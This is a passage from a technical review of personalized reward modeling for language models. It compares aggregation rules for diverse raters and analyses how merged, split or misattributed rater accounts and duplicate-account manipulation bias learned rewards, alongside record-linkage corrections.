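Another option is to learn an embedding for each person, a list of numbers that represents their preferences. The reward model takes it as input along with the prompt and the response, so it can score the same response differently for different people. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) defines each embedding as the sum of a generic part that everyone shares and a personal part. A new user gets only the generic part. Training uses each comparison with both the person's own embedding and the generic one.

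They trained the method on 23,292 comparisons of Reddit summaries by the ten most active workers. It predicted 61.7% of those workers' new choices, compared with 60.3% for an ordinary reward model. Without the generic part of the training, accuracy fell to 58.6%. For workers who were not in the training data, the full method raised accuracy from 59.2% to 60.7%, about the same improvement as for the original ten. The method had no information about the new workers' tastes, so much of the improvement may have come from learning shared preferences better.

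Low-rank reward models are a compromise between a few types and a separate model for everyone. They assume that people's preferences are mixtures of a small number of shared patterns. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, apply this to groups. If a response has d features, they write group u's list of d feature weights as

θ(u) = B w(u),

where B is a table whose K columns are patterns learned from everyone's data, and w(u) says how much of each pattern the group has. With K much smaller than d, each group needs only a few numbers of its own. Ordinary types are the special case in which every w(u) puts all its weight on one pattern. Li and colleagues also tried mixing five shared patterns in their embeddings, but this did slightly worse than a single model for the workers in the training data.

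All of these methods need further training to learn a new person's preferences. With in-context adaptation, a transformer reads a few of someone's past choices and predicts the next one without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a simple one-layer transformer will mispredict some people no matter how many of their choices it reads. This model adds up the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, then applies a fixed linear formula to the total. As someone's preferences get stronger, the total changes less and less because their choices are already almost fully consistent. No single linear formula can therefore recover the strength of everyone's preferences.

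The simple architecture causes this problem. The paper attributes it to two-way choices, but enough varied comparisons do determine one person's weights. In a simulation, the larger GPT-2 model also had trouble adapting to unfamiliar people. Its accuracy was 92.5% for new people similar to those in its training data but 69.4% for people with different preferences. Adding response times raised accuracy for the second group to 87.5%.

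### A comparison across datasets

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Two of these used simulated people, and the third contained five real workers' judgments of Reddit summaries.

Li and colleagues' embeddings gave the best average accuracy on all three datasets, and a separate reward model for each person came second. When people strongly disagreed, the best and worst methods differed by up to 36%. On the real data, most methods performed about equally well. The majority's choice already matched each worker's choice 81–87% of the time, which left little for personalization to improve.

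One simulated person agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this person's preferences, the embedding method captured them only partly, and the ordinary reward model failed to capture them. So the method with the best average accuracy was not the best for the person who most needed personalization.

For new users, a method trained to predict people's choices from small samples came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on full data, using only 30 to 300 judgments per person. But the same method failed to learn from the dataset with the sharpest disagreements. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a general reward model on individual preferences, its performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by as much as 20% for the simulated datasets but stayed about the same for the real one.

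### Why the average has a special status

When a user's type is known, a chatbot can use that type's model. Often the type is unknown, or the developer wants everyone to get the same answer on questions of fact or safety. The developer then has to combine the types' rewards into a single policy, or rule for how the system responds.

Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward because choices reveal only differences in reward, so the data can't show whether a constant has been added to all of one type's rewards. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, a rule must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards if it scores each response using only their rewards for that response and its ranking doesn't depend on these constants. Giving everyone equal weight produces the average, and they say that any other weighting needs a strong justification.

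The joke example shows how a different rule, maximizing the reward of the worst-off type, can fail. If B scores 0 for everyone, A scores +1 for people who enjoy the joke and −4 for those it offends. The worst-off type gets −4 from A and 0 from B, so the system should never tell the joke. But the developer could equally set A to 0 for everyone, which predicts exactly the same choices. B then scores −1 for people who enjoy the joke and +4 for the others, so the system should always tell it.

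With the average, B wins by 0.5 in both cases. But if a group is small and its preferences aren't much stronger than everyone else's, the average will favour the majority every time the two conflict.

### Protecting the worst-off type

MaxMin-RLHF is meant to prevent this. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as the standard approach to fairness between groups. It trains a reward model for each group, then trains the language model to maximize whichever group's reward is currently lowest. This follows the egalitarian principle that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. In the Pell Grant case, it could protect the few students who need the information.

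The arbitrary constants are a serious problem for this rule, but a developer might have a good reason to fix the zero point. For example, the developer could set it at each type's average reward from the starting model, so that the rule identifies the type that has gained least from training. That choice is a judgment about fairness, and the comparisons cannot show that it is right.

Small groups also provide little data for training their own reward models. Mukherjee and colleagues' method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the goal of helping the worst-off group but learns the patterns that groups share from everyone's data. They prove an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. Small groups still have some disadvantage, because each group's own mixture of patterns has to be learned from its own judgments.

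The tests of both methods used two simulated groups with correct group labels, so the results don't show how well either method works with inferred types. For film reviews, both groups wanted concise text, and the minority also wanted it to be positive. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score was 0.69 with shared patterns and 0.59 with separate reward models. A system that used the true rewards reached 0.81.

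For school maths problems, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score, which was 0.415 with the true rewards.

| Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Shared patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
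| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared patterns helped when the minority was very small. Once the minority supplied 15% of the data, separate models worked better, perhaps because borrowing from a majority with nearly opposite tastes then added more error than it removed.

### Minimizing the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a different way to protect each type, which is to minimize the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it would get from a model trained only for it, minus the reward it gets from the shared model. Adding an arbitrary constant to a type's rewards raises both terms equally, so its regret doesn't change.

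Suppose the system tells the joke with probability q. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, people who enjoy the joke have a regret of 1 − q, and offended people have a regret of 4q. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.2.

| Rule | How often the system tells the joke | Regret of people who enjoy it | Regret of offended people |
|---|---|---|---|
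| Average reward | Never | 1 | 0 |
| Worst-off type, with B set to 0 | Never | 1 | 0 |
| Worst-off type, with A set to 0 | Always | 0 | 4 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 20% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 |

No type gives up much more than another under this compromise, which may make it seem fair, but average regret rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and people who find the joke offensive still see it a fifth of the time. The rule ignores how common each type is, so the compromise would be the same whether these people were 3% of the population or 90%.

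Shirali and colleagues' proof does not rule out regret, because regret also depends on the best response available to each type. This dependence is also a drawback. If the system became able to write a response that one type loved, that type's regret for every existing response would rise. This could change how the existing responses compare with each other, even though nobody's opinion of them had changed.

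In practice, Chidambaram and colleagues start with equal weights on the types, train a model with DPO on the weighted data, measure each type's regret, and increase the weights of the types with the most regret. This approximates the exact method, which requires much more computation. Compared with ordinary DPO, it reduced the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73 on the poll questions and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. The personality results list regrets for four groups, although the simulation had three personalities, so at least one group did not correspond to a separate personality.

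### Training directly on the average

Shirali and colleagues found that a method like DPO can train a model for the average reward across types without separate reward models, if one person of every type judges every comparison. The method uses only the comparisons on which everyone agrees.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one person chooses A over B are e^gap. Multiplying the odds for n people gives

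P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(sum of the gaps) = e^(n × average gap).

The unanimous verdicts therefore reveal the average gap, even though the pooled verdicts don't. DPO can use them with a small change, which is to multiply the model's reward gap by n and ignore every comparison on which the raters disagreed.

This wastes a lot of data. In the joke example, if each panel of ten has seven people who enjoy the joke and three who are offended, only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Among the unanimous panels, those choosing B outnumber those choosing A by 148 to 1, which correctly gives an average gap of −0.5.

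Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any loss function that reliably leads to the best policy for the average reward must discard all comparisons on which raters disagree. The result covers losses that, like DPO's, depend on a comparison only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the responses.

In their HH-RLHF simulation, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with pooled labels. For a language model trained with DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers sampled new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which gave every pair a usable label. Real raters would not keep answering the same question until they agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if disagreements eliminated most of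 its data.

The practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the comparisons with the averages and then run DPO. This uses all the judgments but requires training and storing more models. It also needs a reliable way to find the types.

### When one of the types is not real

EM returns as many types as the developer asks for, whether or not they exist. Suppose everyone in the joke example gives five judgments. About 15% of accounts will choose the joke all five times, purely because people who enjoy it choose it 73% of the time. EM could assign some of these accounts to a third type. Its members never chose B, so their choices put no upper limit on its fitted gap.

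Suppose this spurious type takes 1% of accounts from the people who enjoy the joke, and has a gap of +8. The average gap moves from −0.5 to −0.43, so the system still leaves the joke out. The effect is much larger under the maximum-regret rule. The spurious type's regret is 8(1 − q), which equals the offended people's regret of 4q when q is two thirds. The share of answers with the joke therefore rises from 20% to 67%, and would do so whatever the spurious type's size.

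The worst-off rule can be even more vulnerable to a spurious type than averaging is. If the spurious type's scores for both answers are lower than every other type's, that type alone determines what the system does. With averaging, the error it causes is proportional to its share, although a large enough fitted gap between the two answers could still change the result.

Raters who click at random could cause a different failure. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a result that identifies the worst-off group as the one whose ideal model would give the most varied responses, which suggests a group with weak preferences. This can only hold if something fixes the zero point of each group's scores. If so, random clickers are an obvious candidate for the worst-off group. Their reward model gives every response nearly the same score, so if the language model were trained for them, the penalty would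 keep it near its starting point.

More data would make such mistakes less likely, but the worst-off group can be hard to identify. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the amount of data that guarantees the right choice grows with the inverse fourth power of the difference in their measure of variety between the worst-off group and the next one, so halving that difference multiplies the amount by about sixteen.

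A developer could fit the types separately on two halves of the accounts and protect only those that appear in both. This would remove many spurious types, but a real minority with few accounts might fail the same test.

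## How merged, split and misattributed identities distort rewards

Errors in the account record matter when a developer relies on that record, for example by measuring each person's reward gap separately and then averaging the gaps. They don't affect a reward model trained on pooled feedback.

The joke example illustrates how each error works, though the calculations below don't estimate how large the errors are in real data. Suppose every account holds many judgments of the same two answers. The 70% of people who enjoy the joke (gap +1) choose it 73.1% of the time, and the 30% it offends (gap −4) choose it 1.8% of the time. With correct records, the per-account gaps average −0.5.

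### Misattributed judgments

Suppose a share e of the judgments under each account comes from other people, drawn at random from the population. If the account's holder chooses the joke with probability p and the population as a whole chooses it with probability p̄, the account's recorded choice rate is

(1 − e) × p + e × p̄.

With e = 0.1, an offended person's account chooses the joke 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 51.7% = 6.8% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of −2.62 instead of −4. The rate for someone who enjoys the joke falls from 73.1% to 71.0%, and their gap falls from 1 to 0.89. The average gap is then about −0.16.

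| Share misattributed | Gap of people who enjoy the joke | Gap of offended people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | −4.00 | −0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | −3.75 | −0.43 |
| 5% | 0.95 | −3.10 | −0.27 |
| 10% | 0.89 | −2.62 | −0.16 |
| 30% | 0.69 | −1.60 | +0.005 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.07 | +0.07 |

The average changes sign at about 29%. At 100%, the account names carry no information and the result is the same as for pooled feedback.

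The minority loses more because its choice rate is further from the pooled rate of 51.7%. Offended people's rate is 50 percentage points below the pooled rate, while the rate of people who enjoy the joke is 21 points above it, so an error of 10% moves the two rates by 5 and 2 points respectively. The offended people's rate is also at the flat end of the logistic curve, where a small change in the choice rate corresponds to a large change in the gap.

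The rule that minimizes the largest regret is less sensitive to this error. It would tell the joke 20% of the time when the records are correct, 25% at e = 0.1 and 30% at e = 0.3.

Statisticians face the same problem when they combine two files about the same people and match some records to the wrong person. Slawski, West and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling*, treat the combined file as a mixture of correct matches, which follow the true relationship, and mismatches, in which the two records are unrelated. With accounts in one file and judgments in the other, this gives the formula above. Slawski and colleagues note that mismatches typically make relationships look weaker than they are, a problem researchers have studied since 1965. The bias can be very large even when few records are mismatched, according to Wang, Ben-David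 and Slawski (2020), in *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data*.

A developer who knows e can reverse the formula, but the result is sensitive to mistakes in e. If the true value is 10% and the developer assumes 12%, the corrected average is −0.78 instead of −0.5. If the developer assumes 14%, the corrected rate at which offended people choose the joke is negative, which is impossible. Other people made most of the joke choices recorded on offended people's accounts, so the correction has to subtract nearly all of those choices.

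The formula also assumes that misattribution is equally common for every kind of person. Bukke and Slawski (2025), in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, warn that estimates can be significantly biased when the chance of a wrong match depends on the data being analysed. If 10% of all judgments are again misattributed, the average gap is −0.61 when they are all on the accounts of people who enjoy the joke, and +0.25 when they are all on offended people's accounts. Uneven errors are plausible, because people have more reason to rent accounts from countries with higher pay, and preferences may differ between countries. So the overall error rate is not enough to predict the size or even the direction of the bias.

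### Falsely linked pairs

Linked pairs measure disagreement by comparing how often one person chooses the joke twice with how often two random people both choose it. Suppose only a share L of the pairs really come from one person, and the rest join two random people. The chance that both judgments in a pair favour the joke is then

L × (average of p²) + (1 − L) × (average of p)².

Subtracting (average of p)² leaves L × (variance of p), so false links reduce the measured disagreement to L times its true value. In the joke example, the variance falls from 0.107 to 0.085 if L is 0.8. A developer who knows L can divide by it to recover the true variance. If each judgment is independently misattributed with probability e, L is (1 − e)², so an error rate of 10% gives L = 0.81.

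The division does not restore lost precision. The signal shrinks but the random variation stays about the same, so a developer needs roughly 1/L² times as many pairs to reach the same precision, or four times as many if half the links are false.

False links would also weaken Shirali and colleagues' corrected version of DPO. In the joke example, its estimate of the variance of the reward gap is already too low at 1.93, and it would fall to about 1.55 with L = 0.8. If every link were false, the estimated variance would be zero and the method would reduce to ordinary DPO.

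Dividing by L works only if the false links join people at random. If they mostly join people with the same tastes, such as friends who recruited each other, the measured disagreement hardly shrinks, so dividing by L exaggerates it. Missing a true link is less harmful, because if the missed links are random, the developer just has fewer pairs.

### Shared accounts

Suppose one person who enjoys a joke and one who finds it offensive use the same account equally. Together they choose the joke 37.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of −0.51, so the account looks like it belongs to one person who mildly dislikes the joke. Their true average is −1.5. Merging their judgments loses most of the offended person's strength of feeling, just as pooling does for a whole population.

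If everyone shared an account with one randomly chosen person, 49% of accounts would belong to two people who enjoy the joke, 9% to two offended people and 42% to one of each. The average gap across accounts would be about −0.09. If people shared only with others of their own type, the average gap would stay at −0.5. Real households and offices probably fall between these two cases.

A mixture model has to fit the 42% of accounts that combine both types. If the developer sets the number of types to three and each account has enough judgments, the model will represent these accounts as a moderate third type that nobody belongs to. Under the maximum-regret rule, the probability of telling the joke would still be 20%, because this type's regret is never the largest.

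The result is worse with only two types. The best fit leaves the 49% as one type and combines all the other accounts into a second type with a gap of −0.79. This second type is also fictitious, and it replaces the only type that strongly dislikes the joke. The average gap rises to +0.09, and the maximum-regret rule results in telling the joke 56% of the time.

A fictitious type is most likely to appear when many accounts mix the same types in similar proportions. If the proportions vary, the accounts spread out between the real types and look like people with a continuous range of tastes. A few shared accounts among many correct ones would probably be grouped with a real type. For example, if an account chooses the joke four times out of ten, the odds are about 2,700 to 1 that it belongs to the people who enjoy it, because offended people almost never choose it. The offended person's judgments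 would then count as evidence about the majority.

In *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014) merged the film ratings of each of 272 real two-person households into one account. For most households, fitting one profile to the account predicted new ratings less well than fitting two profiles with knowledge of who had rated each film. Separating the two people made little difference when their profiles were similar.

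Their results also suggest that people who share an account tend to watch different kinds of film. In preference data, when the users of a shared account judge different things, their preferences won't average out to look moderate. If Ana mostly rates recipes and Ben mostly rates explanations of computer code, their shared account, rater_17, will look like one consistent person who likes short recipes and long explanations. A chatbot relying on this profile would give Ana long explanations whenever she asked about code.

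### Split identities and duplicate accounts

Splitting one person's judgments between accounts leaves less evidence in each. If someone chooses the answer without the joke four times from one account, the probability that the account's holder is of the offended type is 99%. If the same four choices are split evenly between two accounts, the probability is 85% for each, and with four accounts it is 61%. If everyone's judgments were split so that each account held only one, no judgments would be linked, and the developer would effectively have pooled feedback.

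Splitting also gives a person extra weight when every account counts equally. If everyone who enjoys the joke has two accounts and everyone else has one, the average gap over accounts is (1.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 4) / 1.7 ≈ +0.12. The system would then tell the joke, although every judgment is genuine and no account mixes two people. Weighting accounts by their number of judgments would prevent this if people with two accounts make the same total number of judgments as they would with one. But it would give more influence to people who make more judgments, and a second account may let someone exceed a platform's limits.

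People can also create duplicate accounts on purpose to gain influence. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and economists who design auctions and voting systems call it false-name manipulation. Majority voting is a typical target, according to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023). In the joke example, the joke wins only 51.7% of pooled judgments. If those judgments come equally from 1,000 accounts, someone can reverse the result by adding 35 accounts that judge as often as the others and always reject the joke.

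Averaging the gaps of separate accounts can be manipulated in a different way, because an account that always chooses the same answer can get a very large fitted gap. If that gap is +8, adding about 63 accounts that always choose the joke cancels the true average of −0.5 from the 1,000 correct accounts.

Rules that protect every type regardless of its size may be even easier to exploit, because the attacker needs only enough accounts for the mixture model to detect a new type. Fitting the types separately on two halves of the accounts would not expose the fraud, because the duplicates would probably appear in both.

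*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) measured a similar attack on hospitals that train a shared model by averaging their updates. Fake participants sent pure noise, which swamped the average. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.889 without an attack, 0.826 when fake participants made up 17% of the total, and 0.568 when they made up 33%. A rater has less influence in pooled training, because a single judgment can only favour one answer or the other.

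One defence in the same experiments ignored participants whose updates were too alike. It stopped identical fakes completely, even when they were in the majority. But when each fake added its own random noise, the honest hospitals' updates were more alike than the fakes' updates, so the defence gave the fakes all the weight.

Similarity is a poor sign of duplication in preference data, because two accounts that agree may belong to one person or to two people of the same type. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves a related result about reports in general, that no method can always tell from the reports alone whether they come from independent observations or a single one. Identical reports can come from independent observations, and very different ones can be reworked versions of the same observation.

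### Identity fragmentation in advertising

The most detailed analysis of split identities comes from marketing. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (Lin and Misra, 2021) examines what happens when a company records one customer's phone, computer and tablet as separate customers.

Their introductory example has two customers who each make one purchase, one after seeing two advertisements and the other after seeing four, so the advertisements make no difference. If both customers buy on the device where they saw more advertisements, treating the devices as separate people gives an estimated effect of +0.4 purchases per advertisement. If they see most of the advertisements on their phones but buy on their computers, the estimate is −0.4.

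For a linear model, Lin and Misra divide the bias into three components.

- **Split purchases.** Each device's record contains only part of what the customer bought, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero.
- **Split advertisements.** The data no longer connect a purchase on a computer with an advertisement on a phone. This can push the estimate either way, depending on whether people who see many advertisements on one device also see many on the other.
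- **Spurious correlation.** People who spend more time on their phones see more advertisements there and also buy more there, even if the advertisements have no effect. People may also move a purchase from one device to another after seeing an advertisement.

The overall bias can be positive or negative, and more data does not remove it. Even in a randomized experiment, the bias can go in either direction unless the experiment treats the devices symmetrically and people's choice of device doesn't depend on the advertisements.

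Lin and Misra then split up an online retailer's records of 391,195 customers, which a matching company had linked across devices. The estimated effects of advertisements rose by 40% for search, 50% for social media and 88% for display. The margins of error also shrank, because the split data appeared to contain three times as many people. A developer who counted accounts as independent people would be overconfident for the same reason.

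The components do not carry over directly to preference data. An advertisement and the purchase it causes can end up in different records, but a comparison keeps the two responses and the person's choice together even when the account is split. Each part of the account can therefore still give an unbiased picture of the person's preferences.

The closer parallel is with methods that use one set of a person's records to explain another, such as predicting their choices from an earlier questionnaire or measuring how their preferences change after months of using a chatbot. These methods can't connect the earlier and later records if they are under different accounts. Something like the spurious correlation could also arise if people judge differently at work and at home, because their two accounts might then look like two types.

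Lin and Misra's warning about partial matching applies more directly. In their simulations, linking only some of the split records often moved the estimate further from the truth and sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. The same can happen in the joke example. If everyone has two accounts, each type still has its correct share and the average gap is −0.5. If the developer then links only the offended people's accounts, everyone else still counts twice and the average becomes +0.12. Account-linking methods therefore need to work about equally well for every type.

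### Experiments with scrambled identities

No published experiment appears to have corrupted the rater identifiers in a preference dataset and retrained the reward models. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, where they trained a language model to predict which of four films a user watched next. They grouped users by their profiles, and the training method compared the reward for each prediction with past rewards for the same group. They then replaced some of the group labels with random ones.

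| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Difference between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 points |
| 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 points |
| 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| Standard method without groups | 71.9% | 12.5 points |

Overall accuracy declined slowly, and even labels that were half random were better than none. The difference between groups changed little at first but then rose well above that of the standard method, so very poor labels may be less fair than no labels. However, some of this increase may be noise, because completely random labels should have about the same effect as putting everyone in one group, and a run with one group had a difference of only 10.1 points.

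The same researchers also varied the number of groups, which resembles splitting. The difference between the best- and worst-served groups was smallest, 6.9 points, with 20 groups and rose to 26.9 points with 50. They suggest that the small groups had too little data. Some of the increase would be expected anyway, because the best and worst of 50 results tend to be further apart than the best and worst of 20.

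Other studies give a language model the wrong person's history. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Veltman and Nikolich, 2026) tested this on sorting news articles into categories and found that most of the harm from using a random person's history came from the change of topic. Category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between a user's own history and a random user's. For users outside the training data, their own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 percentage points, too small a difference to be conclusive. Similarly, in *Less Is Personal* (2026), replacing a user's profile with that of someone with similar content lowered the paper's index of output quality only from 100 to 99.1.

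These results suggest that judgments from a similar person do much less damage than judgments from a random one. They also mean a fair test of rater identity should shuffle names only among people who answered the same question. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) did this with annotators' written explanations of their labels. On average, annotator identity accounted for 3.9% of the variation in features of the explanations, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. The identifiers therefore contained a little lasting information about the annotators.

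Testing these effects directly on preference data would be fairly simple. PRISM and Community Alignment both give participants lasting identifiers, so researchers could merge, split or reassign a known share of them, retrain the personalized reward models, and measure which participants' choices become harder to predict.

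## Linking accounts that belong to the same person

If Ana's judgments are stored under both rater_17 and rater_52, a developer can look for evidence that the two accounts belong to the same person. Statisticians call this record linkage, and they developed it for censuses, medical files and other records without a reliable shared identifier. The studies below tested linkage methods on records like these or on simulated data, not on people's preferences between AI responses, so every application to raters in this section is a proposal. PRISM-X linked preference data across two years, but it had lasting pseudonyms and didn't need to infer which data came from the same person.

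### Comparing two accounts

Most record linkage builds on a method that Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*, developed at Canada's national statistics office. It compares two records field by field. For each result, such as "the device agrees", it uses two probabilities:

- m is the probability of that result if the records belong to the same person.
- u is the probability of that result if they belong to different people.

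The ratio m/u measures the evidence for a match. If fields such as device and language setting are independent among matching pairs and also among non-matching pairs, multiplying their ratios gives the combined evidence.

| Field | Result | m | u | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Language setting | Disagrees | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.083 |
| Both together | | 0.045 | 0.006 | 7.5 |

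These results are 7.5 times as likely if the accounts have one owner. But most pairs of accounts have different owners. If the odds of a match were 1 to 1,000 before the comparison, they are now 7.5 to 1,000, a probability of only 0.7%. Raising that probability substantially would take agreement on something that different owners rarely share, such as payment details. If those also agreed, with m = 0.8 and u = 0.0001, the odds would rise to 60 to 1.

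Fellegi and Sunter's own rule sets two thresholds for the combined ratio, without using prior odds. It links pairs above the higher threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a person for review. They proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for review. However, these error rates are separate for matching and non-matching pairs, which can be misleading when matches are rare. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs. If 50 of those are true matches, a false-link rate of 0.1% produces about 500 false links. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) notes that the method is easier to interpret through the probability that each pair matches, which takes the rarity of matches into account.

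A developer can estimate m and u without any confirmed matches. According to *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019), the standard approach is to treat all the pairs as a mixture of matches and non-matches and fit that mixture model with EM, the algorithm that also sorts accounts into types.

The independence assumption is doubtful for raters. Ana and her flatmate Ben might share a computer, an internet connection and a language. Counting these as three independent pieces of evidence could link Ben's own account to Ana's. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage could still work despite some dependence if the files contained enough identifying information, but warned that the ratios would lose their meaning as probabilities.

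### Blocking and consistent links

The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of accounts, so HelpSteer3-Preference's 6,400 raters would form about 20 million pairs. Blocking reduces the work by comparing only records that agree on some reliable field, such as birth year. It also produces fewer false links but misses more true ones, because it never compares records in different blocks. Registered country would be a poor blocking field for raters, since a worker might rent one account in Canada and another in Italy, and blocking would never compare the two.

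If each of two companies allows only one account per person, an account at one company can match at most one account at the other. Fellegi and Sunter's rule can still link one account to several because it decides each pair separately. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) describes a solution that Jaro proposed in 1989. Jaro's method scores each pair by the logarithm of its ratio, then chooses the set of links with the highest total score, using each account at most once.

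Suppose the first company has accounts A1 and A2, the second has B1 and B2, and each account can have at most one link. The scores are 5 for A1–B1, 4 for A1–B2, 4 for A2–B1 and −1 for A2–B2. Linking the best pair first gives a total of 5, because the remaining pair has a negative score and is left unlinked. Linking A1 to B2 and A2 to B1 gives 8. Sadinle proved that choosing the links with the highest total score finds the most likely set of links if the comparison results are independent once the true links are known.

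The restriction doesn't help when one person has several accounts at the same company. *Detecting duplicates in a homicide registry using a Bayesian partitioning approach* (Sadinle, 2014) studied a similar problem in a United Nations list of killings during El Salvador's civil war, where relatives and friends could report the same death separately. Deciding separately whether each pair of records matches can produce contradictions, such as linking record 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, but not 1 to 3. Choosing a complete grouping of the records avoids this, but there are 115,975 ways to group ten records and more than 1.3 billion to group fifteen.

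### Keeping more than one possible grouping

Bayesian linkage estimates how probable different groupings of records are instead of choosing one. *A Bayesian Approach to Graphical Record Linkage and De-duplication* (Steorts, Hall and Fienberg, 2013) treats each record as a possibly distorted copy of an unobserved person's details. The algorithm starts with each record in its own group, which represents one person. It then repeatedly picks two records and proposes merging their groups, or splitting the group if they already share one. The share of sampled groupings that put two records together estimates the probability that they belong to the same person.

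They tested the method on 57,077 records from three waves of an American survey of older people, using only date of birth, sex, state and regional office. It gave a 99.5% probability that one man's record matched a particular record in each of the other two waves, and this was correct. Overall, it missed 11% of true links. The paper gives two conflicting false-positive rates, 4.6% and 37%, for what appears to be the same run.

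The method estimated that the records belonged to 35,992 people, when the true number was 34,945. The estimate was only 3% too high, but its standard error was 19, so it was about 55 standard errors from the truth. Steorts and colleagues think it was too high because people had moved between states. The spread of the sampled groupings shows how uncertain the links are if the model is right, but not how wrong the model might be.

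The prior also affects which accounts the method links. Steorts and colleagues treat every assignment of records to people as equally likely before seeing the data. When the method allows duplicates within a file, this implies that 1,000 accounts belong to about 632 people on average. If nearly every rater has just one account, this prior would encourage false links. Steorts and colleagues acknowledge that a better prior is hard to design.

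A developer's reward estimates could account for the uncertainty about links. In the earlier example, where two accounts each chose the answer without the joke twice, an account's holder has a 99% probability of being the offended type if both accounts belong to one person and 85% if they don't. With a 60% probability of a match, the average is about 93%. Doing this for a whole reward model would mean training it on many sampled groupings of accounts, which could take a lot of compute.

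It takes less work to link only the clear cases, and Sadinle developed estimates that leave uncertain links unresolved. But any partial linking would give too much weight to a type whose links were more often uncertain. None of these methods can handle a shared account properly, because they assume that each record belongs to one person.

### Correcting for wrong links

Some links will be wrong, and wrong links usually make strong preferences look weaker. Lahiri and Larsen published a correction for linear regression in 2005. Bukke and Slawski explain that it requires knowing the probability that each link is correct. The correction works by predicting the data as recorded, including the linking errors. If a judgment is Ana's with 80% probability and Carl's with 20%, the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.8 times Ana's probability of choosing it plus 0.2 times Carl's. Fitting this combined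 prediction avoids treating Carl's choices as Ana's.

In one of Bukke and Slawski's simulations, 97% of the links were correct in one half of the data and 28% in the other. Ignoring the linking errors gave a slope that was wrong by 14% on average. The Lahiri–Larsen correction reduced this to 0.04%, but the researchers gave it the true error rates, which a developer would rarely know.

The two-component mixture of correct matches and random mismatches that Slawski and colleagues use can estimate the error rate as part of the analysis. For a preference judgment, let y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. The likelihood of one recorded judgment is

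L = (1 − e) × σ(g)^y × (1 − σ(g))^(1−y) + e × p̄^y × (1 − p̄)^(1−y),

where g is the supposed rater's reward gap, e is the share of misattributed judgments and p̄ is the pooled share of choices for A. The first part applies if the link is right, and the second if the judgment came from a random person.

EM alternates between estimating the probability that each judgment is correctly linked and refitting the reward model with those probabilities as weights. For the joke example with e = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

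| Supposed rater | Recorded choice | Probability that the link is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Offended by the joke | Joke | 24% |
| Offended by the joke | No joke | 95% |
| Enjoys the joke | Joke | 93% |
| Enjoys the joke | No joke | 83% |

This makes the inferred types less sensitive to stray judgments. If an account chose the answer without the joke four times and the one with it once, the earlier calculation gave a 65% probability that its holder was offended. Allowing for 10% misattribution raises this to 81%. But if an offended person did like one joke, the method would probably attribute that choice to someone else.

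The error rate can also vary between records. Slawski and colleagues studied linked birth and death certificates. They assumed that 2,159 links made by hand by research assistants were all correct, and let the error rate for the others depend on how common the person's name was. A developer could similarly trust accounts that had recently passed an identity check. The reward model's training code would need few changes, since the method only reweights the judgments.

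The gains are smaller for choices between two options than for more detailed data. About half of all mismatches leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged, so errors are hard to detect. The table shows Slawski and colleagues' simulation results for a coefficient whose true value was 1. The figures after ± are standard deviations across repeated simulations.

| Mismatched records | Estimate without correction | Estimate with mixture | 95% intervals containing the truth, without correction | With mixture |
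|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 ± 0.13 | 1.08 ± 0.18 | 95% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.92 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.22 | 91% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.85 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.27 | 77% | 98% |
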